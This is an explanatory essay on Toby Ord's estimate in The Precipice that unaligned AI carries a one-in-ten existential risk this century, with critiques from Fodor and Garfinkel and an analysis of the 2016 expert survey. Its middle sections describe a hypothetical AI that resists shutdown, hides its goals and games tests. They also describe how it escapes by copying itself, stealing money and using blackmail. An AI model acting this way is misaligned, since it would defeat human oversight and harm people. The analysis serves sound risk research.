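# Unaligned AI in Toby Ord's The Precipice: the one-in-ten estimate

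## What is The Precipice, and what does it mean by existential risk?

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) puts the chance that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals do not match human values, destroys humanity's long-term potential within the next hundred years at about one in ten. He puts the total risk from all dangers, including asteroids and engineered pandemics, at one in six, which he compares to Russian roulette. He guesses that the total risk over the twentieth century, including the nuclear standoff, was about one in a hundred. These figures cover any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, including but not limited to extinction. They are Ord's considered judgements, not measurements, and he warns that they "can't be precise and are open to revision".

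### Ord and his book

Ord is an Australian who studied computer science and philosophy in Melbourne before moving to Oxford for graduate work. According to *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (Lofthouse, 2020), an interview for Oxford's alumni, one of his doctoral supervisors was Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher who was already writing about humanity's possible end in the 1980s. *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers*, in Times Higher Education, traces the book to that doctorate.

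Early in his career, Ord worked on the ethics of global health and poverty and advised the World Health Organization, the World Bank and the British government. In 2009 he founded Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. He also helped start effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. He turned to the long-term future "only reluctantly", he writes, because it seemed so much more abstract than suffering in the present. By 2020 he was a senior research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose founding director, Nick Bostrom, had introduced the term "existential risk" into philosophy in a 2002 paper. The institute closed in 2024, and Ord is now a senior researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to its staff page *Dr Toby Ord*.

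Ord had been working on the book for a couple of years when he described it to a London audience in Effective Altruism's *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord* (2018). He had considered writing an academic book but decided against it because he wanted people like his grandparents and his parents, who had marched against nuclear weapons, to take the idea seriously. He found arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an astronomical number of future people needlessly nerdy and a little like a trick. He already put the total existential risk at one in six and the risk from AI at about 10 percent, so the AI estimate is more than a year older than the book. The book's notes use 2019 numbers as the current ones.

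The British edition came out on 5 March 2020 and the American one on 24 March, as Covid-19 was spreading through both countries. The timing helped the book get attention, and an extract about pandemics was the most read article in the Guardian's US edition on launch day, according to the podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). Ord told Axios in *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) that Covid-19 was not a plausible existential threat, though the fumbled response to it worried him.

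### Existential catastrophe

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk that threatens to cause one. "Potential" means everything that people and their descendants could still do and be. Humanity is about two hundred thousand years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, so Ord thinks nearly all of that potential is still unrealized.

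Humanity could lose its long-term potential in three ways. The most obvious is extinction, for example from an engineered disease that leaves no survivors. In an unrecoverable collapse, some people live on, but civilisation falls everywhere and never comes back. Ord's example in London was a permanent return to life before agriculture. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives in a terrible form that nobody can ever change. His example was a Nazi Reich that lasted a million years. He doubted that the Nazis could have made their rule last that long, but thought that advanced surveillance and genetic engineering might one day make this possible. All three outcomes involve what Ord called "getting locked into a bad set of futures".

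The requirement of permanence excludes most of what people ordinarily call catastrophes. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, and Europe recovered. A nuclear war could fill the upper atmosphere with soot, ruin harvests for years and perhaps kill 90 percent of humanity, but it would not meet the definition if the survivors could rebuild. Ord thought in 2018 that a mostly coastal country such as New Zealand might survive with its civilisation roughly intact. His estimates for nuclear war and climate change, about one in a thousand each over the century, look low beside the harm either could do because they cover only the chance that humanity never recovers.

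The same point explains why Ord's one-in-six estimate is much lower than that of the cosmologist Martin Rees, who in 2003 gave civilisation about an even chance of collapse in the twenty-first century. Ord told Lofthouse that Rees was including collapses from which civilisation might recover, and Ord suspects that Rees would put the chance of extinction below one in six.

Ord puts outcomes as different as extinction and tyranny under one name for a practical reason. People mostly learn to manage danger by trial and error. When a bridge falls, engineers build the next one better. People can't learn this way from an event that permits no recovery, so the precautions have to work the first time, whether the event would kill everybody or only trap them.

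Ord's definition refers to "humanity", but in a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he says he does not mean to exclude the value of the environment, other animals or "successors to Homo sapiens". This matters for AI because he allows that people might one day create artificial beings who deserve to inherit the future, as children do, and that this could be a great outcome. But he thinks that nobody knows how to do this, and that a system that took over by accident would more likely pursue something trivial.

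Not every moral philosopher accepts grouping extinction with permanent dystopia. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the procreation asymmetry, the view that it is bad to create people whose lives will be miserable but not good to create people whose lives will be happy. Someone who holds this view could find a peaceful extinction acceptable, even welcome, and a permanent dystopia monstrous. Ord answers that the view may be wrong, and that people can still change their minds as long as they survive. The reviewer replies that survivors in a permanent dystopia may have lost that option. This unresolved dispute is about how bad the outcomes are and doesn't affect their probability. But a reader who cares much more about one outcome than the other will want to know how the one in ten divides between them, especially since the reviewer suspects that dystopia makes up an unusually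 large share of the risk from AI.

### The Precipice

The book's title is Ord's name for a period of history that he says began with the first atomic test in 1945, when people first had a technology that might let them destroy themselves. He compares it to a walk through the mountains where the only way forward is a crumbling ledge along a cliff. He draws on the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wrote that humanity had become powerful without becoming "commensurately wise". Power here means what technology allows people to do, which has grown exponentially on many measures. Ord sees no comparable growth in wisdom, meaning foresight, restraint and institutions that work. One of his examples is the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ warfare, which had four employees and a smaller budget than an average branch of McDonald's.

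Ord stresses that he is not against technology, since without it a natural disaster would eventually destroy humanity. He also thinks humanity will probably get through the Precipice. But a period this dangerous cannot last. If each century carries a one in six chance of existential catastrophe, the chance of surviving is five in six for one century, about 69 percent for two, a little under half for four and about 16 percent for ten. Either humanity brings the risk down and keeps it down, which Ord calls existential security, or its luck runs out within a few centuries. This argument depends heavily on the size of the estimate. At a steady 1 percent per century, humanity would have an even chance of lasting almost seven thousand years, and Ord concedes to Wiblin and colleagues that the Precipice could then last a very long time.

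The dividing line in 1945 is based on a distinction between natural and anthropogenic risks. Natural risks, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, would exist without human activity, while anthropogenic risks, such as nuclear war, climate change, engineered pandemics and AI, result from it.

Our species has survived natural risks for about 2,000 centuries. If those risks had carried even a 1 percent chance of extinction per century, the odds of surviving this long would be about two in a billion, so the true figure must be far lower. Ord puts it below one in 2,000 per century. There is no comparable record for anthropogenic risks. People have lived with nuclear weapons for less than a century and have never lived with AI more capable than themselves.

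### AGI and alignment

Ord worries most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to match or outperform humans at almost every task. No such AI existed when he wrote. In 2017 DeepMind built a program that taught itself chess in about four hours, well enough to beat the best human players, but it could not do unrelated tasks such as booking a train ticket. Ord describes general intelligence as the ability to overcome "a diverse range of obstacles to achieve one's goals". This breadth concerns him because he credits humanity's control over the rest of the world to its unmatched mental abilities.

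Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals match human values. A system can be unaligned without being hostile to people. If a manager pays call-centre staff by the number of calls they finish, the staff may hang up on customers, because the number of calls is a poor measure of what the manager wants. A capable AI system with a poor target raises the same problem, and people might also be unable to correct it. Ord says that people need to solve this problem before such systems become more powerful than humans.

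### Credences and conditional probabilities

Ord's estimate of a one-in-ten chance within a century is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. An actuary can estimate what share of sixty-year-olds will die within the year from records of millions of earlier lives. There are no such records for existential catastrophe, because it can happen at most once, and extinction would leave nobody to record it.

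People use credences all the time. Suppose a woman has made an offer on a house and thinks the seller is 80 percent likely to accept. The seller will answer this offer only once, so she cannot repeat the event and count. She can still use the estimate to decide whether to keep viewing other houses, and she should lower it if the agent mentions a higher bid. A refusal would not prove the estimate wrong, because she had allowed for a 20 percent chance of one.

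Ord's example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President Kennedy told an adviser soon afterwards that the chance of its ending in nuclear war had been "somewhere between one out of three, and even". Paul Nitze, who advised Kennedy's war council, said 10 percent. Neither knew that the Soviet forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons ready to use against an invasion fleet. Ord thinks that both were somewhat too pessimistic given what they knew, and that the later discoveries bring his own figure to between 10 and 50 percent. The crisis shows that sensible people can give very different probabilities for a one-off event, and that new information can change their estimates a lot.

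Ord gives numbers because he thinks words are too vague. He points out that "a grave risk of human extinction" could mean anything from 1 percent to 99 percent.

Many of the book's figures also depend on conditional probability, the chance that one thing happens given that another has. Say the woman thinks that, if the seller accepts, there is a 90 percent chance that the bank will lend her the money. Her chance of getting the house is then 80 percent of 90 percent, or 72 percent. In general:

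P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Ord also applies the rule to the Cuban Missile Crisis. The risk to humanity was the chance of nuclear war multiplied by the chance that such a war would destroy humanity or its civilisation, and Ord considers it far from certain that a war would do so. Writers on such close calls tend to treat the chance of nuclear war as if it were the chance of the end of humanity.

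The estimate for AI has the same structure. Ord gives about an even chance that AI surpasses humanity within the century, and about a one in five chance that humanity loses its future if it does. Multiplying the two gives one in ten. Someone who puts the danger from AI at one in five may therefore agree with someone who puts it at one in ten, if only the first is assuming that AI surpasses humanity.

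## How does the book say AI could cost humanity its future?

Ord sets out the danger from AI in chapter 5, in a section titled "Unaligned artificial intelligence". The online post *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces the section from pages 137 to 149 of one edition, and the reading list *The development of artificial intelligence* gives its pages as 138 to 152 in another. The page numbers below come from the softcover.

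Most of the section follows one scenario, in which researchers build a system more capable than people, fail to give it human values and lose control to it. Ord doesn't number his steps, but the scenario depends on six claims:

1. Researchers build AGI that surpasses people in almost every domain, and they do so this century in spite of the warnings.
2. Humanity controls its future because of its mental abilities, so a system with greater abilities could take that control away.
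3. The builders fail to give the system human values, because nobody knows how to write those values down or teach them reliably.
4. A highly capable agent with the wrong goals has reasons to resist shutdown, gather resources and hide what it is doing.
5. Such an agent can turn its abilities into power over the world, even without a body.
6. Humanity never regains control, and the future that follows is far worse than the one it could have had.

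### AI as it stood in 2019

Ord starts in the summer of 1956, when a small group of mathematicians and computer scientists met at Dartmouth College and set out to build machines as intelligent as people. Over the next decades the field did very well at logic and games and badly at much else. By the 1980s researchers understood that the tasks people find hardest, such as calculus and chess, are easier for a computer than the ones they do with little thought, such as recognising a cat or picking up an egg. Many researchers gave up on general intelligence and wrote specialised programs instead.

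Deep learning revived the old ambition. Its users train a neural network, a program loosely modelled on the brain, by adjusting it over a very large number of examples instead of writing out rules. By 2019 such networks could tell breeds of cat apart better than people could, translate almost as well as a human translator, and imitate a person's voice from a few minutes of recordings.

Ord thinks the most important sign of things to come was how these systems learned games. Chess programs went from amateur level in 1957 to superhuman level in 1997, but only because people built a great deal of chess knowledge into them. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess without such help. The same algorithm also taught itself Go, and within eight hours it played far better than any person. Ke Jie, the reigning Go champion, concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

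An algorithm that researchers designed in 2015 matters more to the argument. It learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the 1970s at levels well beyond human ability. It had only the pixels on the screen and the score to work with, whereas a chess program starts with the exact position of every piece. On page 141 Ord calls systems like the Atari program a proof of concept for artificial general agents, because a single method coped with many very different environments.

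The Atari program used reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a reward or a punishment, and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The rule that determines what earns reward is called the reward function, and in an Atari game it is the score. Ord describes deep learning combined with reinforcement learning as a leading candidate for how people might eventually create AGI, and he has agents of this kind in mind for the rest of the section. Language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, have since come to dominate the field. But according to a summary of the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord now thinks that reinforcement learning is making them pursue goals too.

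Ord supports premise 1, that AGI arrives this century, with a 2016 survey in which machine-learning researchers on average thought it more likely than not. He warns that the survey measures only what experts find plausible, and that they disagreed a lot.

### Why greater ability might bring control

If enough people agreed, they could choose among a huge variety of futures, which chimpanzees and blackbirds can't do. Ord attributes this difference to human mental abilities. On page 143, he writes that if researchers created a system that surpassed people in almost every domain, people should also expect to lose their position as the most powerful species, unless they had "a very good plan to keep control".

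The comparison with other animals was already familiar. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the example of gorillas, whose survival now depends on what people decide, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes of "the gorilla problem". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the wider worry about machines back to the computing pioneer Alan Turing.

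The comparison is a single case. It shows that a very large gap in ability can leave one species in charge of the others, but not how large the gap has to be or how long the change takes. An important difference is that chimpanzees had no part in designing humans, while people will design AGI and could try to design it so that humans stay in control.

Ord considers two ways humanity could keep control of its future. Builders could make a system that always obeys human commands, or one that is free to do as it likes but has goals so close to human goals that it works towards the future people want. He reports that the few researchers working on such plans are finding them much harder than they expected, and that they are also the leading voices of concern.

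### Why human values are hard to specify or learn

Builders can either write an agent's reward function themselves, as with the Atari score, or have the agent infer it from an expert's behaviour. For example, an agent learning to fly a drone can watch a skilled pilot and work out which rewards would best explain what the pilot does, such as a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. Russell, who teaches at Berkeley and co-wrote the most popular textbook on AI, helped to develop this approach.

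On page 144 Ord argues that neither method will easily extend to human values, which are too complex and subtle for anyone to write down. Inferring them from behaviour is also far harder than inferring what a drone pilot wants. A pilot has one fairly clear task, while people's behaviour reflects habit, error and ignorance as well as their values. Even a perfect reading of one person's values would not be enough, because people hold different values, change them, and are often unsure about them, and nobody has settled how to combine them into one set of goals. Ord concludes that any near-term attempt would produce "only a flawed copy", with important things missing.

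A weak system with slightly wrong goals may be mostly harmless, but a more capable one changes more of the world, and its results drift further from what people want. Ord illustrates this with two works of fiction. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, people are comfortable and shallow. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, robots protect people so thoroughly that people have nothing left to do. Each world contains something people value but is terrible because something else is missing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, made a similar argument about ten years before the book. He held that leaving out a single value, such as the wish for new experiences, could make an otherwise well-designed future worthless.

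Ord considers even this close to a best case, because it assumes the builders are trying to capture human values. He expects some developers to care more about winning wars or making profits, and thinks their systems may be much more dangerous.

### Why an agent might resist shutdown

Ord thinks that switching an AI system off as soon as it does something bad could eventually fail, even if the system doesn't fear death or resent its makers. Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, although nobody gave it a survival instinct.

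Staying switched on is then an instrumental goal, one that an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. Ord derives several more on page 145. An agent that maximises reward would resist any change to its reward function, because it can predict that the change would lead it to get less of what it currently counts as reward. It would collect computers, money and human helpers to help it shape the world. People would predictably interfere with all of this, so it would have a reason to hide its plans until they could no longer put up meaningful resistance. It would also have a reason to take control of the future from humanity, since that control would secure its other goals.

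This part of the argument comes mostly from Bostrom, who defends two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If so, nobody can count on a machine becoming good just because it becomes intelligent. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals, so almost any mistake in the final goal could lead to conflict with people. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a similar case in 2008.

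On page 146 Ord says that the AI system in his scenario works out that its goals differ from human goals, which gives it a motive to deceive people. This is his reply to sceptics, who sometimes joke that the scenario needs a machine clever enough to take over the world but too stupid to see that nobody wanted this. Bostrom gives the same answer. In his example, which *Superintelligence 12* summarises, people ask an AI system to make them smile, and it manipulates their facial muscles. The system knows that they meant something else, but its goal is to produce smiles. Ord says that researchers do not yet know how to make a system that changes its own goals to fit those of its makers when it notices such a mismatch.

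He adds that researchers may find a way, or may build AGI on different principles that avoid the problem. The reasoning applies most clearly to an agent that plans far ahead and tries to get as much reward as possible. A system that answers a question and then stops would gain little by preventing its own shutdown, so premise 4 depends heavily on what kind of system people build.

### How a system without a body could gain power

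Ord argues that an AI system could take over without robots, using only words, pictures and sounds. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan won power by using words to convince millions of others to fight for them, not by physical strength. Ord blames Hollywood for the idea that an AI system would need robots.

He then describes one possible path, which also appears in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), his abridged version of the section for the science magazine Nautilus. The system first gains access to the internet and hides thousands of copies of itself on badly protected computers around the world. Destroying it would already be practically impossible, because somebody would have to erase every drive that might hold a copy. Next it takes over millions of unsecured machines for their computing power. It steals money from their owners' bank accounts and recruits people with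 payments, blackmail or propaganda. At this point, Ord writes, it would be as powerful as a well-resourced criminal underworld and much harder to get rid of. Human hackers and criminals have already done each of these things.

Ord admits the final stage is more speculative, because the system has to become more powerful than states. He suggests it might take over most of the world's computers and run millions or billions of cooperating copies, or use its stolen computing power to make itself far more intelligent. It might also invent new weapons, manipulate world leaders, or have its human helpers use weapons of mass destruction to cripple everyone else. He notes no AI system of the time could do any of these things.

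Ord calls the path a lower bound on what is possible, since a far more intelligent system could exploit weaknesses that people haven't thought of. The path could still be unlikely. He bases the early stages on things criminals have done, and the last stage on analogies with a handful of dictators and with humanity's own rise from fewer than a million individuals to control of the planet. He thinks an AI system, unlike any dictator, would be practically immortal because of its backup copies and could turn captured money or computers directly into more copies of itself.

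### How humanity loses control for good

Ord writes on page 148 that even a takeover that killed nobody could easily be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have permanently given up control of its future. The outcome would depend on how a small number of people had set up the system. Ord allows that humanity might be lucky and get a good or decent future, but it might equally get a deeply flawed one that nobody could ever change.

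Ord spends only a few sentences on why an AI takeover would be permanent, but most of the reasoning is in his earlier steps. Human tyrannies often end when the tyrant dies or his successors change their minds. An agent with thousands of backup copies would not die, and if it protects its reward function from change, as premise 4 implies, it would not change its mind either.

### The slow slide and deliberate misuse

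Ord names two other ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the first, people gradually hand a growing share of power to AI systems, and more and more of the future serves goals that aren't human. This could happen without any AI system escaping or rebelling. A company might let an AI system run its purchasing because the system is cheaper than its staff, and its competitors might then have to do the same. If this happened across business, government and the armed forces, each step could make sense to the people who took it, yet they might end up unable to change course.

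Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had described something similar in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. He worried that AI systems would become very good at pursuing what people can measure, such as higher profits or lower reported crime, while the harder-to-measure things those numbers stand for were lost. The advocacy site Keep The Future Human likewise presents losing control of AI and ceding control to it as separate predictions.

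The slow slide needs fewer premises than a takeover. It requires that AI systems become very capable, that their goals are somewhat wrong, and that people can't take power back later. It doesn't involve secret plans or stolen computers, so refuting premise 5 does not address this danger.

The other route is deliberate misuse of extremely powerful AI, where the system may do exactly what its owner wants but the owner's aims are harmful. A dictator with obedient AGI could watch every citizen and crush any revolt, perhaps for as long as the machines kept running. Solving the technical problem of getting AI to obey would not prevent this and might even make it easier.

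Ord gives each of these two routes a single sentence, and he left both out of the Nautilus version. He concentrates on seizure of control because he finds it the most plausible existential risk from AI. He doesn't argue for this in detail, and he says experts disagree about which of the three risks is greatest. He adds that even if all his arguments are wrong in their details, a world where people are no longer the most intelligent beings could bring unforeseen dangers.

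### What AI researchers thought

Ord calls this the most speculative case for a major risk in the book, so he asks what people in the field make of it. Oren Etzioni, a prominent AI researcher, had dismissed it as "very much a fringe argument" and said that famous outsiders were worried while people who worked on AI were not. Ord counters that Russell had warned strongly of the danger and set up a centre at Berkeley to work on alignment, and that Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief scientist, had given similar warnings and helped to develop alignment research. Ord also took the 2016 survey as a sign that the view was not a fringe one.

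Ord thinks that people who played down the risk from AI and people who urged caution disagreed less than they seemed to. Those who played it down mostly said that AGI was decades away and that regulating research immediately would be a mistake. In 2020, most of those who urged caution agreed that AGI was decades away, and they usually asked for alignment research, not regulation. On this reading, the two sides mainly disagreed about whether a danger that far off was worth worrying about yet.

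Ord traces some of the remaining tension to different uses of the word "conservative". When the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi first discussed an atomic bomb, Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the bomb would work and take precautions. Ord saw the same split at a 2015 conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Everybody there wanted conservative assumptions about progress, but half meant that science might go slowly and half meant that the danger might come quickly. Two years later, at Asilomar in California, AI researchers agreed on a set of principles, including planning against existential risks in proportion to their expected impact.

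Ord defends premise 1 against the objection that researchers who see that AGI might destroy humanity's future have every reason not to build it. He answers that researchers vary in what they believe, and that the least worried will go ahead. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which any one of many people can act alone, so the one who most underestimates the danger decides for everybody. Even somebody who put the risk at 10 percent might accept it in the hope of getting most of the benefits. A government can restrain its own researchers, but states face the same temptation in their dealings with one another, and Ord thinks treaty compliance would be even harder to check for AI than for biological weapons.

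Ord's account of the disagreement fits people who accept his premises and differ about timing. Two critics in 2020 objected to the premises themselves.

### James Fodor's objections

James Fodor, a member of the effective altruism movement, published a long criticism of the book in 2020. Like Ord, he gave AGI about an even chance of arriving this century, but he thought the book made it look closer than it was. He pointed out that an Atari player has few possible moves, sees nearly everything that matters and always knows the score, whereas real life involves countless possible actions, unreliable information and often no clear measure of success. Fodor also doubted that researchers could overcome deep learning's weaknesses, such as poor generalisation from one task to another, without substantially new ideas.

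Some of this was already out of date. In 2019 programs from OpenAI and DeepMind competed with leading human players at Dota 2 and StarCraft II, games with hidden information and vastly more possible moves than Atari games. Both games still had a clear winner, so Fodor was right that a score made learning easier, but language models have since done many kinds of useful work without one. This is now the weakest part of his case, though it was also the least important to his conclusion.

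Fodor's more important objection is to premises 2 and 5, which connect intelligence with power. He argues that human intelligence has not changed fundamentally in ten thousand years, while human power has grown enormously because people became better able to cooperate in large numbers and build on the work of earlier generations. Hitler and Stalin, the dictators in Ord's example, were not the greatest minds of their time either. They won control of existing states through oratory, administration and scheming. An AI system without a body would struggle to inspire the loyalty or fear that they did, and its human helpers might turn on it.

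Ord has a good answer to some of this. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the abilities he has in mind include communicating, learning, and working in teams across generations, as well as ordinary intelligence. If people gained their power through cooperation, the worry is a system that cooperates better than they do, and millions of copies of one program might be very good at that. It is also not obvious that such a system would need a body, since plenty of people take instructions from managers they have met only on a screen. But Fodor's history does make one of Ord's claims harder to defend. The dictators show that a person can take over an existing power structure, which is weaker evidence that a newcomer could build one in secret.

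Fodor disputes premise 4, arguing that Ord has assumed one particular AI design without saying so. Human beings often settle for good enough outcomes, follow habits or avoid risks, and it isn't clear that they have anything like a reward function. An AI system might be similar, and then it would have no particular reason to usurp humanity. Fodor also thinks researchers will probably be able to copy a whole human brain in software before they can build AGI any other way. People could raise such a copy much as they raise children, who mostly come to share their society's values.

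The brain-copying argument looks weaker now. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's account of a long dispute about the speed of AI progress, notes that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. The point about design is stronger, and Russell gives the best reply to it. He argues that AI research has traditionally aimed at machines that achieve whatever objective people give them, as fully as possible. If the field works that way, it will produce maximising systems unless researchers deliberately change course. This makes premise 4 a reasonable default, but it leaves open how likely researchers are to change course. A modest goal doesn't guarantee safety either, since the robot whose only goal is to fetch one cup of coffee still has a reason to stay switched on.

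Fodor's last objection is to premise 6. Evolution shaped human motives, but people have lived by an enormous range of values and social arrangements. Fodor expects a superintelligent agent to revise its goals over time too, so an AI system that subjugated people might not do so forever. He accepts that this would not help if the system had already killed everyone.

A change in the system's goals would help only if it favoured humanity, and there is no obvious reason to expect that from a system that had subjugated people because it didn't care about them. Ord's argument that an agent would protect its reward function also counts against Fodor's view, but only for the kind of agent Fodor doubts people will build.

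Fodor turns these judgements into numbers, which he says nobody should take very seriously. He gives AGI a probability of one half, and one in ten each to its gaining the power to usurp humanity, its having a reason to do so, and its keeping control or causing extinction:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005

Fodor's total is one in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's estimate. Both put the chance that AGI arrives at one half, so they differ only on the risk after that, which Ord puts at one in five and Fodor at one in a thousand. If a system that had already taken over would almost certainly keep control, Fodor's last factor would rise to nearly one and his total to about one in 200. He also treats his steps as roughly independent, but they may not be, because whatever stopped the builders from noticing that a system had bad goals might also stop them from noticing that it was gaining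 power.

### Ben Garfinkel's doubts

Ben Garfinkel, a colleague of Ord's at the Future of Humanity Institute, set out his doubts at length in a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He had recorded it about a year before its release, as he explained in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, so he addressed the older arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky and not *The Precipice*. According to 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that produced the podcast, he supported the growth of AI safety research and thought work on AI was among the best ways to improve the long-term future. But he felt that the arguments had received too little scrutiny given how much money and how many careers depended on them.

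One doubt is whether AI's abilities would jump suddenly. In the classic scenario, a single system goes from unremarkable to overwhelmingly powerful while the rest of the world stays much as it was. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separates two ideas that writers tended to run together: that AGI will appear suddenly, and that its abilities will explode after it appears. He considers the first less likely.

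Gradual progress in AI bears on premise 5 and on the part of premise 4 about concealment. If AI systems improve over many years, people should encounter systems that deceive clumsily before they encounter ones that deceive well, and they can learn from the failures. Other people will also have AI systems of similar strength, which they can use to catch or stop the dangerous one, so taking over would be much harder than if nobody else had anything comparable.

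The historical record favours Garfinkel, though not decisively. The research group AI Impacts looked for technologies that had made more than about ten years' worth of earlier progress in a single step. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports that such jumps seem to be rare, and that the arguments for treating AGI as an exception are uncompelling but not conclusively wrong. A commenter on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* looked at 50 technologies and found big jumps much more common than the 5 percent others had assumed. The sample was informal, and the commenter conceded that one example, the printing press, was probably mistaken.

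The best reply is that Ord's version doesn't need a sudden jump, and neither does the slow slide. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that progress can be continuous and still very fast. A continuous change over two years might leave governments little more time to react than a change over one week. Ord does mention that progress could come very suddenly, through a breakthrough, through running the first intelligent systems on thousands of times as much hardware, or through systems that improve themselves. But he offers this as a reason to begin work early, not as a step in the takeover. Gradual progress does give people a better chance to notice the problem and correct it, which should lower a reader's confidence in premise 5.

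Garfinkel's other main doubt is about goals and applies to premise 3. He points out that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and doesn't establish how goals will develop in the systems people actually build. In machine learning, the same training process shapes both a system's capabilities and its goals, though the classic stories can leave the impression that engineers first create a very capable mind and then give it a goal, perhaps the wrong one. Suppose engineers train a robot to clean houses and reward it only for removing dust. It would break vases and frighten the cat long before it could threaten anybody, and the engineers would have to improve its goals in order to sell it. On this view, making a system more useful and giving it better goals are largely the same job.

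A defender of Ord can accept most of this. Premise 3 is that engineers' attempts to capture human values will leave something out, not that engineers will pick goals at random. Ordinary testing removes only the faults that testers can see, and a fault might show itself only in situations that never came up in training, such as the first time a system has a real chance to escape human control. If premise 4 is right, a capable enough system would behave well during the tests because it knew what they were for.

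Garfinkel's two doubts reinforce each other here. If progress is gradual, there should be a period when systems have bad goals but are not yet good at hiding them, and engineers could use it to learn how to find and fix the problem. But they might only learn how to remove the visible signs. Neither Ord nor Garfinkel could check which was more likely in 2020, because no AI system was yet capable enough for a test.

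## How did Ord arrive at one in ten, and what does the figure cover?

Ord had no data to calculate the risk from, so he estimated it in two parts: how likely AI is to surpass people within a century, and how likely humanity is to lose its future if that happens. Surveys of AI researchers support the first estimate fairly well, but the second rests mostly on his own judgement.

### One in two times one in five

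Ord lists his estimates for every risk in Table 6.1 of the book, where unaligned AI has one in ten. He explains that, very roughly, he starts from "the overall view of the expert community". He takes that view to be something like a one in two chance that, in the coming century, somebody develops AI agents able to outperform humans in almost every task. A reader of the book has to infer the remaining number by division:

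0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2

Ord confirmed this number when he spoke to Wiblin and colleagues, in an interview that came out two days after the British edition. He gave about a 50 percent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and "only an 80% chance" that humanity comes through the transition still in charge of its future. That leaves a 20 percent chance of losing it:

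0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

The one in two and the one in ten are therefore in the book, and the one in five comes from the interview.

Fodor complained that Ord doesn't explain how he derived his probabilities, which makes them impossible to scrutinise. Ord writes that they also draw on knowledge of the risks that he couldn't fit into his chapters, and he told Wiblin and colleagues that he didn't expect the book to compel a reader to accept the numbers. The complaint is a little too harsh for the AI estimate, since Ord gives his starting point and the size of each factor. But he doesn't explain why he puts the chance of losing control at 20 percent and not 10 or 40.

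The multiplication counts only catastrophes that follow the arrival of AI more intelligent than people, so it also leaves out the chance that weaker systems cause one.

### The 2016 survey

Ord's main evidence for the one in two is the survey he also used to show that worry about AI was not a fringe position. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues describe it in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In May and June 2016 they wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues for machine-learning research, and 352 (21 percent) replied.

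The team asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three probabilities or dates. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached a 10 percent chance after nine years and 50 percent after 45 years, in 2061.

The 21 percent response rate may have biased the results, because researchers with strong opinions may be more likely to reply. The team tried to limit this by keeping the survey to 12 minutes and leaving its subject out of the invitation. They also looked up 399 researchers who had not replied and found only small differences from the respondents in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. This check can't show whether the two groups held different opinions about AI. Still, Grace and colleagues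 point to a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who asked a wider range of specialists a nearly identical question. His median dates for an even chance were 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists, close to the 2057 he would have got from the machine-learning researchers.

### How the wording moved the date

The team instead asked some respondents when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation people could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than humans. Their averaged forecast gave an even chance of this within 122 years, or by 2138, compared with 45 years for the other question.

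These two forecasts make little sense together. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but it was 77 years later.

The way people had to answer mattered too. The team asked some respondents for the year by which the chance would reach a given level, and others for the chance by a given year. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers, without the curve-fitting:

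| What the question was about | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within a set time |
|---|---|---|
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | 15, 40 and 100 years | 10% in 20 years, 30% in 40 years |
| Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 50, 90 and 200 years | 0.01% in 20 years, 3% in 50 years |

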